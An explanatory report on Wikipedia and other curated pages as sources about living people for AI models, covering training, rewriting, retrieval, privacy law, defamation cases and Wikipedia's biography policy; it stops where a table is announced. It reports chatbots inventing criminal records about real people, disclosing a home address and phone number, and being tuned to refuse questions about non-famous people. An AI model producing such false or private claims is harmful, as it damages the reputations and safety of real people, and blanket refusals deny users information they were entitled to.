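# Wikipedia and other human-edited reference pages as sources on living people in AI training data

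## What does it mean to take a description of a living person from a reference page?

A language model is a program trained on text to predict the next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produce their answers this way, and people ask them for facts about other people, like a senator's voting record, a footballer's age or the name of a novel's author. Some of these answers are false. One remedy is to take the description of a person from a reference page that people write, check and correct, especially Wikipedia, the volunteer-edited online encyclopaedia.

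A chatbot can take a description of a living person from a reference page in three ways. Developers can include the page in the text a model trains on, they can have a model rewrite the page and train on the rewritten versions, or the chatbot can look the page up when someone asks. If an editor later corrects the page, the chance that the correction reaches a reader depends a good deal on which of these happened.

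### People in the training text

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. *Wikimedia data for AI* (Johnson, Kaffee and Redi, 2024) describes this text as having no explicit task attached to it, with the model learning only how words relate to one another. Much of the text comes from the web, where people often write about other people in news reports, match results, book reviews and staff pages. A model can learn biographical facts from this text without anyone setting out to teach them, because to predict the words that follow "the prize for best first novel went to", it has to learn something about who won.

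Some of the information that comes in this way is private. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) estimate that large web collections contain millions of pieces of personal information. They took 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) and gave the research model Pythia-6.9b the words that came before each one in the original document. The model reproduced the item exactly in 13.6% of cases. Collections of captioned images also contain names. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) searched one for the names of about 48,000 well-known living people and found 45,829 of them.

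Some people appear in training text far more often than others. Readership of their Wikipedia pages helps distinguish the most-mentioned people from the least-mentioned, but does little to rank the least-mentioned among themselves. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could count mentions directly because the makers of the OLMo models publish all of their training text, some 7.4 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). From a random sample of people, they kept the 200 with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest, and compared the counts with Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation was 0.82, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly, though choosing the two extremes pushes that figure up. Among the 200 least-mentioned people alone, the correlation was 0.003, so page views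 did not help predict who appeared more often.

Current models usually get basic facts about famous people right. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, gave three commercial models only the names of 995 people with the most-read biographies on English Wikipedia. The models claimed to recognise between 93% and 99% of them. They gave the right occupation for a little over nine in ten of those they recognised, and were right 95% to 97% of the time about whether the person was alive. Two of the three also claimed to recognise between 14% and 20% of a set of made-up names, and the third about 5%. So even for the best-documented people, models are sometimes wrong about whether the person is alive, and a confident answer doesn't prove that the model has any information about the person.

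### Curated pages, and what oversight means

A curated reference page is a page in an encyclopaedia, biographical dictionary or database that named or accountable people select, check and correct. For older reference works, institutions appointed experts to do this work. Anyone with an internet connection can write or revise a Wikipedia article, though the articles still cite what experts have produced (DW, 2026). Both kinds of work count as curated here, though they also differ in how quickly a correction can be made.

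"Human-overseen" is a broader term for any text that people write or check and can change or remove. It does not mean that the text is correct. An error can stay on an overseen page for years if nobody who notices it fixes it, or if everyone who reads it believes it. Wikipedia is also a tertiary source, one that brings together what other publications have reported, so an editor can follow those publications faithfully and still copy their mistakes.

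Jimmy Wales, who co-founded Wikipedia, told the Associated Press in January 2026 that he was glad AI models train on it "because it's human curated". He was comparing this with training a model only on posts from the social network X, which is an easy comparison. Still, human curation has a modest advantage. People can ask someone to change a sentence on a curated page, but for most sentences in a web scrape, no such person exists or can be found.

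### The size of Wikipedia

In December 2025, English Wikipedia had around 7 million articles and over 5 billion words, or roughly 700 words an article, according to the Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026). All the language editions together had more than 66 million articles.

Over the past decade, people opened Wikipedia pages about 508 million times a day on average, and about half of those views went to the English edition. In 46% of the months since 2015, the most-read English article was about a prominent person. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site, reported in October 2025 that human page views were down roughly 8% from the same months of 2024. It blamed generative AI and the AI summaries in search results. Crawlers and other automated visitors viewed pages more than 88 billion times in 2025.

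*Living people* (2007), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost, reported that about 11% of English Wikipedia's articles were about living people. The edition had fewer than 3 million articles then, and the share may well have changed since.

Estimates of the number of Wikipedia editors depend on who counts as an editor. Seets and colleagues cite more than 600,000 active users across all languages, 45% of them on English Wikipedia, counting anyone who has made at least one edit in the past thirty days. Wikimedia Canada (2026) reports nearly 250,000 volunteers who write, edit and fact-check. The site is better described as human-overseen than human-written, because bots approved by Wikipedia make nearly 40% of all edits, doing routine work such as updating statistics, repairing links and undoing vandalism.

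According to The Signpost (2026), new Wikipedia registrations fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 a month in 2025, while the volume of edits rose by 37%. The drop in registrations matters to anyone who relies on human editors to check a page, because the ability to correct a page is more useful when there are people to do it.

### An invented novelist

An example will help, and it is better to invent one than to speculate about a real person. Nerys Valcombe does not exist, and neither do her books or her prize. Her encyclopaedia entry reads in full:

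> Nerys Valcombe (born 1968) is a British novelist. She wrote *Low Water at Carrow* (1997), *The Assessor's Daughter* (2006) and *Nine Winters* (2019). *The Assessor's Daughter* won the Penhallow Prize in 2007. In 2008 a newspaper reported a former student's claim that the novel drew on the student's unpublished manuscript. Valcombe denies the claim.

Most of the entry can be broken into separate facts. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) treats a personal fact inside a model as a link between a person, a property and a value, such as Valcombe, year of birth, 1968. Staufer compiled 243 such properties, from "occupation" and "spouse" to "convicted of", using Wikidata, a structured database and sister project of Wikipedia. Valcombe's birth year, books and prize all fit this form without loss.

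Putting the dispute in the same form produces something like "Valcombe, copied from, a student", which turns an allegation into a fact and drops the denial. The two sentences on the page are accurate only if they keep the words that attribute the claim, and fair only if the denial is kept with them.

### Three routes from the page to an answer

In the simplest case, the entry goes into the training text as it stands. The Wikimedia Foundation regularly publishes copies of the site's text at one moment, called snapshots or dumps, and these have been available since at least 2005. Johnson and colleagues describe how researchers then remove pages with no content of their own, such as redirects, and strip out the formatting markup, leaving something close to ordinary prose. A cleaned version on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had over 100,000 downloads in August 2024. The model trains on Valcombe's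 entry as it read on the day of the snapshot.

After training, the model contains no entry that anyone can edit. Staufer contrasts this with a search engine, which keeps an index pointing to outside documents and can drop a document by deleting its line in the index. A language model holds what it has learned across its parameters, the many numbers that training adjusts, and none of them links directly back to a page. If Wikipedia's editors change Valcombe's entry the next morning, the model does not change.

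Developers can also turn the entry into new text before training on it. In synthetic rewriting, a model rephrases the source, so that "won the Penhallow Prize in 2007" might become "the 2007 Penhallow went to Valcombe", or a question with its answer. Developers have long reshaped Wikipedia for training. Johnson and colleagues list question-and-answer sets made from it, and a project that used article titles as inputs and the cleaned articles as the expected outputs. With synthetic rewriting, the model trains on wording that no Wikipedia editor has seen. Whether the editors' checks of the original entry still apply to the new version depends on how faithful the rewriting was. In Valcombe's case, much depends on whether the rewriter kept "claim" and "denies".

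In retrieval, the system looks up the page when someone asks a question and gives the text to the model along with the question, so no training is involved. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) describes one way companies get the material. The paid service offers a downloadable file of each language edition, updated every hour, which suits training; a way to request the latest version of a single article, which suits retrieval; and a live stream of changes. Its customers include Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity. With retrieval, a correction that an editor makes at noon can be in a chatbot's answers the same afternoon.

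A model that retrieves a page can still draw on what it learned in training. In a further experiment, Wang and Song wrote short texts about ordinary people, gave those people the names of celebrities, and told the three models to label each person using only the text. Where a text contradicted the celebrity's real details, none of the models used the remembered ones. Where a text left the details out, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the celebrity's occupation 17% of the time; the models from Anthropic and Google never did. The result applies only loosely to encyclopaedia look-ups, because the task was labelling and the names were famous, but it suggests that errors are more likely where a page leaves something out. Valcombe's entry doesn't say where she lives or whether she is married. If someone asks, a chatbot that has retrieved the page may answer from older and less careful text, and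 the reader can't easily tell which parts of the answer came from the page.

### What is different about the living

A reference page about a living person can become wrong without anyone editing it, because the person's circumstances change. This seldom happens to a page about someone long dead, such as Jane Austen. The novelist Emily St. John Mandel's divorce became final in November 2022, but in December Wikipedia still listed her as married. The BBC's *Why Emily St John Mandel asked for help getting divorced on Wikipedia* reports that when she tried to amend the page, she learned that an editor needed a published source other than herself. She then asked on social media for a journalist to interview her about it. The BBC and Slate both did, and the page was updated. Kirkus Reviews' *Emily St. John Mandel Gives an Unusual Interview* quotes her calling the page "a time capsule". A snapshot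 from the first half of that December would still describe her as married, and any model trained on it would have learned from that outdated claim.

Mandel's case also shows that living subjects are often the best authority on a fact, but editors cannot use what they know until someone publishes it. Philip Roth was in a similar position in 2012, when he wrote an open letter in the New Yorker to correct what Wikipedia said about the inspiration for one of his novels. Suppose that Valcombe was born in 1969, but her entry says 1968 because of a misprint in a publisher's catalogue. Editors who check the entry against the catalogue will keep confirming the wrong year until a source prints the right one, even though Valcombe could correct it in a sentence.

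Living people can also be hurt in ways that go beyond reputation. If a festival organiser asks a chatbot about Valcombe and reads that she copied her prize-winning novel, the organiser may invite someone else, and Valcombe might never find out why.

Living people can also object. Under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, people have rights to see the personal data an organisation holds on them, to have it corrected and, in some circumstances, to have it erased. People use these rights. Staufer cites an average of 47,000 requests a month asking Google to remove particular web addresses from the results for a person's name, 84% of them from private individuals. Google grants many of the requests about matters such as a home address or sexual orientation, but far fewer about professional life or wrongdoing. Valcombe's complaint would probably fall into one of those last two categories.

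A request of that kind specifies a web address, which a language model doesn't have. European authorities disagree about whether the model itself contains personal data. The data protection authorities of Hamburg and Denmark have argued that it does not, because its parameters record statistical relations between tokens. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, holds that models trained on personal data cannot always be assumed to be anonymous, and that developers have to assess whether someone could extract the data by reasonably likely means. If Hamburg and Denmark are right, Valcombe could still object to what a chatbot tells people about her, but she would have no legal claim over the parameters that produced it.

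## Why might descriptions of living people need a human check?

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who reported on court cases for years. In August 2024, according to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, to see how it would pick up his articles. Copilot falsely described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a convicted criminal whose crimes included offences against children. The descriptions fitted defendants whose trials Bernklau had covered.

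Magnussen and Böhme report in *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research* that the answer also contained Bernklau's phone number and home address, along with a remark that it was unfortunate for someone with such a past to have a family. A stranger who recognised the address might well have believed the rest. The Decoder reported that prosecutors declined to press charges and that Microsoft could delete the entries only temporarily. Copilot then stopped answering any questions about Bernklau, which also made him harder to find as a working journalist.

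### How a byline becomes a criminal record

Exactly how Copilot produced the error isn't public, and Magnussen and Böhme write that researchers do not yet fully understand the causes of such errors, but the likely cause in this case is fairly plain. A language model learns which words tend to appear together, and Bernklau's name appeared at the top of many trial reports, a few words away from "defendant", "confessed" and "sentenced". German newspapers often withhold a defendant's surname, so the reporter's may have been the only full name on the page. A human reader knows that a byline names the writer, but in plain text it is a name followed by an account of a crime, and a model asked about that name can respond by linking the person to the crime.

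Heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* points out that lawyers and judges run the same risk, because their work also puts their names next to other people's offences. Authors and journalists are especially exposed because they publish a great deal under their own names, most of it about someone else. If a poisoner narrates *The Assessor's Daughter*, by the invented novelist Nerys Valcombe, nearly every review will put Valcombe's name within a sentence or two of a poisoning.

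The same thing can happen to anyone who speaks publicly about an event. In one case Magnussen and Böhme list, a model described a German journalist who had interviewed a rapper as the rapper's wife. In another, a New York state legislator had called on another politician to resign over a sexual harassment case, and the model described the legislator as the accused.

### Eight kinds of error

Magnussen and Böhme use the term "personal-data accuracy failure" for any inaccurate statement that a model makes about an identifiable person. They looked for examples in three databases of AI incidents, a set of data protection complaints and the research literature, and sorted what they found into five kinds, which became eight after discussions with experts. The examples below are theirs. Most come from reported cases or earlier research, but the last is invented.

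| Kind | What goes wrong | What a model stated | What is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | The model makes something up | A former student accused Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, of harassment | Turley has no connection with any such matter |
| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it changes | Brian Hood was an offender in an Australian bribery scandal | Hood was the whistleblower |
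| Relation | A real link between two parties becomes a different link | Mark Walters was treasurer of a gun-rights foundation | Walters received an award from it |
| Identity | Two people with similar names run together | One Senator Grundy served in both the 1830s and 1930 | Felix Grundy and Joseph R. Grundy served a century apart |
| Time | The information is out of date or has the wrong date | Nicola Sturgeon was Scotland's first minister in December 2024 | Sturgeon announced her resignation in February 2023 |
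| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama was born in Kenya | Obama was born in Hawaii |
| Context | A statement loses its setting | Bob Marley told an interviewer that he shot a sheriff | The line comes from one of his songs |
| Inference | The model adds a conclusion that nothing supports | Alice is a woman and therefore a mother | Alice has no children |

Turley's case shows how convincing an invented fact can look. The model attributed the accusation to a *Washington Post* article dated 21 March 2018, but both the article and the accusation were invented. Most readers would probably trust the newspaper's name and not check. A reader who did check would have had to search for the article, fail to find it, and then decide whether that meant it didn't exist.

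Hood's case is worse in one respect, because a search would seem to confirm the false claim about him. The bribery scandal at Australia's Reserve Bank happened, and accounts of it name him. Someone who only checked whether his name and the scandal appeared together would find plenty of pages, and would have to read one properly to learn that he had exposed the wrongdoing.

Many cases involve several kinds of error at once. The false record that Copilot gave Bernklau is an error of role, and the comment about his family would count as an inference, a category that includes moral judgements. The list gives little indication of how common each kind is, because Magnussen and Böhme found few documented cases, and in many of those someone had already complained to the company or a regulator. The list leaves out errors that nobody noticed or that the victim never saw. Magnussen and Böhme also expect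 that more kinds may turn up.

### Why some of these are not hallucinations

Several of these errors don't fit the term "hallucination" well, though people often use it for any false statement by a model. The term usually means a fluent statement that the model's training text or the facts do not support. Magnussen and Böhme compared three influential definitions and found that they classify quite ordinary cases differently. Under the broadest, by Zhang and colleagues, any answer that conflicts with known facts is a hallucination. Bang and colleagues prefer to compare the answer with the training text or with the material given to the model. They would not call an answer a hallucination if it agrees with that text but the world has since changed.

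On that narrower view, output that describes Sturgeon as still in office may faithfully reproduce the model's training text. The same can be true of the claim about Obama's birthplace, since people wrote it many times before any chatbot existed. In the Grundy example, every date is correct for one of the two senators, and none of the three definitions covers people who share a name.

Reference pages are more useful for fixing these errors when a model has faithfully learned something false or outdated than when it has garbled accurate text. A page that somebody keeps up to date is a good source of corrections, but if the original text was right, there is nothing in it to correct. Bernklau's trial reports, for example, may have been entirely accurate. A separate page stating that he is a journalist who covers trials could help counter the misleading pattern, but this helps less than correcting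 a mistake.

### Holmen's complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, from Trondheim in Norway, has never had a public profile. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that a court had convicted him of murdering two of his children. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. In March 2025, the Vienna privacy non-profit noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority (noyb, 2025).

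The false story included some true details. ChatGPT correctly gave Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children, and its age gap between two of them was close to the real one. The complaint doesn't explain where these details came from, and there was no body of crime reporting that mentioned his name to account for the rest of the story. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, quotes Holmen's worry that "people think that there is no smoke without fire". The true details would make that reaction more likely.

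The complaint is based on the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, which also applies in Norway. It requires an organisation to keep the personal data it processes accurate and up to date, and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. This duty applies whether or not anyone complains. People also have separate rights to correction, which the law calls rectification, and to erasure, which they exercise by making a request.

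An earlier complaint had shown how hard it is to use the right to rectification against a language model. Reuters' *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024) reported that in April 2024 noyb acted for a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. According to heise online, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block certain prompts. If the company could not correct a fact as simple as a birthday, it is hard to see how it would have corrected a whole invented biography.

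On Holmen's behalf, noyb asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and fine-tune the model (train it further) until its statements about him were accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on the use of his data during the investigation and suggested a fine. OpenAI had answered Holmen's own complaint with a template reply. OpenAI warns users that its output may not be accurate, and noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model cannot meet the legal standard. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*, noyb argues that "a tiny disclaimer" is clearly not enough.

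By the time of the complaint, ChatGPT could search the web and no longer repeated the story. No decision by Datatilsynet appears to be public. Jurisdiction may also have been an issue. Under the GDPR, one national authority usually leads on a company that operates across Europe, and for OpenAI that would be Ireland's. The complaint argues over several pages that OpenAI's Irish office makes no real decisions about ChatGPT, and that Norway can therefore act on its own.

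Other European cases have not settled the matter. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, but the Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the Italian decision as the only final one that any European authority had reached about ChatGPT's launch period. The court had not yet published its reasons, and an appeal was still possible. The authority's findings concerned issues such as the legal basis for training and the lack of age checks, so even if the fine had survived, it would have had little bearing on false biographies. Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 did lead OpenAI to introduce a privacy notice and a way for people to opt out of having their data used in training.

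### Walters v. OpenAI

American law addresses the same kind of error through defamation, which covers false statements that damage a person's reputation. The first major test came in Georgia, after Frederick Riehl, a journalist researching a lawsuit that involved the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link. After further attempts, it produced a summary that said the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host with ties to the foundation, of embezzling its money. The lawsuit contained no such accusation.

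Riehl sat on the foundation's board and found the claim suspicious. Within about an hour and a half he established that it was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI anyway. In May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial, on three separate grounds.

First, the court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". ChatGPT had shown him repeated warnings about mistakes, he knew from experience that it sometimes made things up, and the lawsuit was more recent than its training data.

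The second was fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released a product knowing it would sometimes invent things. The court replied that this would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it was, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters had offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made substantial efforts to reduce such errors, and Walters did not rebut this.

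The third ground was damages. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual harm and was not seeking compensation for any. He had not asked for a retraction either, which ruled out punitive damages.

Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, calls the claim so weak that it offers only limited lessons. The most important may be that very few such claims can succeed if a general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is enough to defeat them. But the outcome also depended on Riehl, who had the experience to doubt the answer and the contacts to check it. A festival organiser who asks a chatbot about Valcombe would lack both the experience and the contacts.

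Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects the "reasonable reader" argument to weaken as people come to trust AI systems more. Tedone adds that a claimant in England and Wales has to show serious harm to reputation, which would be difficult if only one person read the statement and did not believe it. Evidence is also a problem with chatbots, because answers vary between users and the claimant may have no way to find out how many people saw the false version.

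### Search summaries reach the courts

Two American rulings in 2026, both involving Google, reached the opposite result, but they decided only that the claims can proceed.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued in Delaware over 22 statements that Google's AI tools allegedly produced between August and October 2025, including invented criminal convictions and invented accusations of sexual assault. Google did not argue that any of the statements was true. It relied heavily on the Walters ruling, but Adams (2026), the judge in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, found that the ruling did not fit the case well. The Georgia court had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about what the reader saw and knew. Delaware also does not require a claimant to prove that anyone believed the statement.

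The bigger difference was whether the company had been warned. Starbuck says he first complained publicly to Google in December 2023 and that its legal department received two letters from him in the summer of 2025, before any of the 22 statements appeared. If he can prove that the relevant people at Google knew about the problem and did nothing, that could count as evidence of actual malice. Walters had no comparable evidence. Starbuck had already settled a similar suit against Meta in August 2025.

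The second case involves James Keene, who once worked undercover in a prison for the FBI to gather evidence against a suspected serial killer named Larry Hall. His memoir about it became the television series *Black Bird*. According to his complaint, people who searched Google for his net worth in May 2025 got an AI Overview, the summary that Google places above its search results, stating that he was serving a life sentence. One version added that he had murdered three women. Keene is not in prison and has not killed anyone. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that each summary cited and linked to a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statements.

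The error looks much like Bernklau's. Any account of Keene's undercover work also has to mention Hall and the crimes, and the summaries apparently attributed the killer's record to the man who had informed on him. Unlike in Bernklau's case, the system seems to have had a suitable page available. Google argued that users could easily have checked the summary against the link. The federal court in Illinois was not persuaded, reasoning that someone who searches for a person's net worth wants facts, and that a citation makes the summary look more reliable, so many readers would see no need to open the page. Google also pointed to its standard warning that summaries may include mistakes, but Keene disputes that the warning appeared, and the court left that question for later.

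Keene complained to Google three times in the early summer of 2025 and says that the company apologised and blamed its AI. In an amended complaint of October 2026, he alleges that new false statements kept appearing until late that September. Google had not responded when Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) came out. The allegations are unproven, and Keene will have to show actual malice because he is a limited public figure. If the allegations are true, three direct complaints from the subject did not permanently stop the errors.

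A court in Munich has gone further than either American judge, though its case concerned companies. Google's summaries had described two German publishing firms as known for dubious business practices, confusing them with other firms. The court held Google responsible and ordered it to remove the statements, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*. PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* notes that the order is a preliminary injunction, not a final judgment.

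### Could another model do the checking?

People can't read every chatbot answer before it goes out, but they can check the text that a model learns from or looks up, and they can respond to complaints. A second model could check every answer within seconds and at little cost, but it would have to be good at finding the first model's mistakes.

If a second model is used to check the first, both may well have learned the same false claims, because developers train on many of the same web pages. Suppose each model is wrong about 5% of the facts in a set of biographies. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same fact only 0.25% of the time, and agreement would be strong evidence that they were right. If both learned their errors from the same pages, that figure could be close to 5%, and the second model would catch almost none of the first model's errors.

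There is some evidence that several models can fail on the same material. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple models gave misinformation, both before and after the charity published articles on the claims. The material was mostly viral stories, however, and the exercise did not measure how often two models make the same mistake about a person. Magnussen and Böhme also raise the concern that one system's false output can end up in another system's input.

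The worry applies less to pure invention. The invented story about Holmen had no source that a second model could also have learned from, so another model would probably have told a different story or none. Checking by model may therefore work fairly well against errors of fact but rather badly against a rumour that thousands of people have written down. A checker that can search the web should also catch many outdated claims, such as a statement that a politician still holds an office they have left.

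Asking a model about its own errors is less promising. Starbuck's complaint cites Google's AI as the source for its claim that the AI had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to disbelieve everything the AI produced except this figure. The judge let the figure stand for the time being, because a claim only has to be possible at that stage. The figure is very weak evidence of how many people read the statements, since a chatbot usually can't access records of other users' conversations.

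Some facts also appear in no text at all. Newspapers do not report that a man in Trondheim has not killed his children. A model that searches for confirmation of the murder story will find nothing, but it would also find nothing about many true events in the lives of private people. Holmen himself could have settled the question. Riehl could get the facts through his seat on the foundation's board, and Emily St. John Mandel knew she was divorced before any publication said so. In each case, a person had or could get information that was not yet available to any system working only from text.

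This is an argument for being able to reach people, which human review does not always make possible. An editor who has never met Valcombe and works only from published sources has much the same evidence as a model with a search engine, but can still write to her publisher, notice that two sources copied a third, or take a complaint seriously. How useful human review is depends on whether somebody does these things.

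### Models that decline to answer

The best argument against relying on human review is that models may learn to decline to answer instead of guessing, and some have become good at it. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, takes the general factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining. In October and November 2026 it found rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If the ChatGPT model that Holmen asked about himself had guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Argon, it would most likely have replied that it had no information.

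The figures come from questions that are not specifically about people, and a model could be more or less cautious about a private individual than about chemistry or history. The rate also doesn't measure how much a model knows. Suppose one model misses 5 questions in 100 and guesses on 59% of those, while another misses 80 and guesses on 4%. Both give about three false answers per hundred questions, but the second also declines to answer 77, which many users would find maddening.

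A company might reasonably accept more refusals on questions about people. Magnussen and Böhme suggest penalising wrong answers about people more heavily than other errors in training, or teaching a model to refuse questions about anyone who is not famous. The second idea would protect people like Holmen, about whom there is little to say. But it would be bad for a novelist with a small readership, who wants readers to find accurate information about her and may have no Wikipedia page.

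A model that declines to answer only when it finds no information would still have answered in three of the worst cases, because information was available. Copilot had years of Bernklau's reporting to draw on, and accounts of the Reserve Bank scandal name Hood. Google's summaries of Keene cited a page about the right man, but the page did not contain the claims.

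## How do Wikipedia's editors control what is said about living people?

For about four months in 2005, Wikipedia's article on the American journalist John Seigenthaler falsely linked him to the assassinations of John F. Kennedy and Robert F. Kennedy. Seigenthaler was a friend of Robert Kennedy and had worked for him. An unregistered editor wrote the article on 26 May as a joke for a colleague, and later explained that he hadn't realised anyone used Wikipedia as a serious reference. Three days after the article appeared, a volunteer corrected the spelling of "early" but changed nothing else.

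A friend told Seigenthaler about the article in September. A colleague then replaced it with his official biography. The next day, another editor removed the biography for infringing copyright and replaced it with a short new article. Anyone could still read the false version in the page history, the public list of a page's earlier versions, until October, when Jimmy Wales asked an administrator to hide it. Answers.com and Reference.com, two websites that copied Wikipedia's articles, kept showing the false version for about three more weeks.

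Seigenthaler tried to find out who had written it, but the editor's internet provider would not identify its customer without a court order. At the time, Wikipedia displayed an IP address beside every unregistered edit, and a critic of the site traced this editor's address to a delivery firm in Nashville. Wikipedia now gives unregistered editors temporary account names instead, so an outsider could not easily do this today. People with access to the underlying addresses may use them only to deal with vandalism, harassment and other breaches of the rules (Sifaoui, 2025, *Wikipedia clarifies rules for accessing and disclosing temporary account IP addresses*).

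In December 2005, Wales stopped unregistered people from creating articles on English Wikipedia, though they could still edit existing ones. Under this rule, the prankster would have had to register an account first. On 17 December, Wikipedia also gained a policy called "Biographies of living persons", or BLP. Under BLP, anyone who finds an unsourced claim like the one about Seigenthaler should now delete it, whether or not they know it is false.

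### The rules for living people

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, as of May 2024, requires editors to remove contentious material about a living person immediately, without prior discussion, if it is unsourced or poorly sourced. The rule covers praise as well as criticism, and it applies everywhere on the site, including lists, usernames and the talk pages where editors discuss articles. On other subjects, editors often mark a doubtful sentence as needing a citation and leave it for someone else to fix. Some also see little harm in an unbalanced article because they expect somebody to improve it eventually. The policy doesn't allow editors to leave biographies unbalanced in this way, because the subject could suffer in the meantime.

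The burden of proof lies with whoever adds or restores a statement. Invented claims are hard to disprove, so most would stay if the burden lay with whoever removed them. Wikipedia normally bars editors from undoing other people's changes to a page more than three times in a day, but removals of this kind are exempt. Editors don't always agree on what qualifies, so the policy advises them to ask for help in a serious dispute instead of relying on the exemption.

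Sources also have to meet a higher standard than usual. Editors must leave out claims that only tabloids have published. They cannot use trial transcripts or other court records to support a claim about a living person, or take someone's birth date or home address from public records. They may use such a document only to supplement a reliable publication that has already discussed it. A court file is often closer to the events than a newspaper, but it may contain untested accusations, and a volunteer would have to work out what they mean and whether they concern the right person of that name. Copilot got this wrong when it described Martin Bernklau as a defendant in trials he had only reported on.

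Other people's blogs, social media posts and self-published books are not acceptable either, because no editor or publisher reviewed them. It is less clear whether an organisation's own publications count as self-published. A dispute over reports by GLAAD, an American LGBTQ advocacy group, helped prompt *Verifiability/SPS RfC* (2025), a Wikipedia request for comment (a formal discussion open to all editors) on self-published sources. *Latest news from Centralized discussions* (Bri, Smallbones and Soni, 2025) reported that editors agreed to rewrite the section on self-published sources but could not agree on the new wording.

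Editors can use what a person has published about themselves only if it is not unduly self-serving, makes no claims about other people and does not cover events unrelated to the subject. There must also be no reasonable doubt that it is authentic, and the article must not depend mainly on such material.

Suppose again that Valcombe was born in 1969 but her entry gives 1968 because of a misprint. If she posted from a verified account that it was her birthday and gave her age, editors might accept the post as a source. They would probably still have to show both years, because when reliable sources conflict on a birth date, the policy requires editors to give each date rather than choose the most likely one. Subjects have more trouble correcting their marital status after a divorce, because the divorce is also a fact about someone else. This may help explain why Emily St. John Mandel needed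 an interview to get her divorce onto her page.

### Allegations and private people

For a public figure, an allegation belongs in the article if it is relevant and several reliable publications have documented it, even if the subject dislikes any mention of it. Editors must describe it as an allegation and include any denial. In the policy's example, a politician denies an affair that several major newspapers have reported, and the article should mention the allegation without stating that the affair happened.

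Valcombe's entry mentions one newspaper's report of the former student's claim. By this test, editors should remove both the claim and her denial unless they can find other reliable reports of the dispute.

Editors also have to take care with categories, the labels at the foot of a page that group articles, because a category name can't show that a claim is alleged or denied. The policy allows them to put someone in a category for criminals only if the offence is relevant to the person's notability, reliable publications have reported it, and the person has a conviction that no appeal has overturned.

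Private people get more protection. Editors should generally not write a separate article about someone if three things are true: reliable sources cover the person only in connection with a single event, the person is likely to keep a low profile, and either the event was insignificant or the person's part in it was minor or poorly documented. A passenger interviewed after a train crash would normally appear only in the article about the crash, if at all. John Hinckley Jr. has his own article because his attempt to assassinate Ronald Reagan was significant and his role was well documented.

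If a person who is not a public figure is accused of a crime, editors must seriously consider leaving the accusation out of every article until a court convicts them. The wording has broadened since 2024. A newer version also covers people whom the authorities merely suspect or call a "person of interest", and it requires the conviction to be for the crime in question. Wikipedia's essay on topics to avoid, which is editors' advice rather than policy, quotes this version.

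The essay also describes a conflict that editors may be unable to resolve. Wikipedia's neutrality rules require an article to reflect what reliable sources emphasise, so if most coverage of someone is about an alleged crime, the article should be too. But if the person is not a public figure, the rules on living people favour leaving the allegation out. When editors disagree about whether someone is a public figure, each side can cite a policy, and no version of the article will satisfy both.

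Editors considered a simpler rule, "do no harm", while developing the policy. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, they rejected it because it was incompatible with neutrality. For example, an accurate account of a minister's fraud conviction harms the minister, but leaving it out would mislead readers. The policy therefore requires editors to consider possible harm, but not always to avoid it.

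These are English Wikipedia's rules, and other language editions write their own. The Wikimedia Foundation's *Biographies of living people* (2009), a board resolution amended in 2013, sets out principles that no edition's local policies may override.

### What happens to an edit

Most Wikipedia pages are open, so a change appears as soon as someone saves it. The table lists the main controls in roughly the order they apply to an edit, though many edits go through only two or three.

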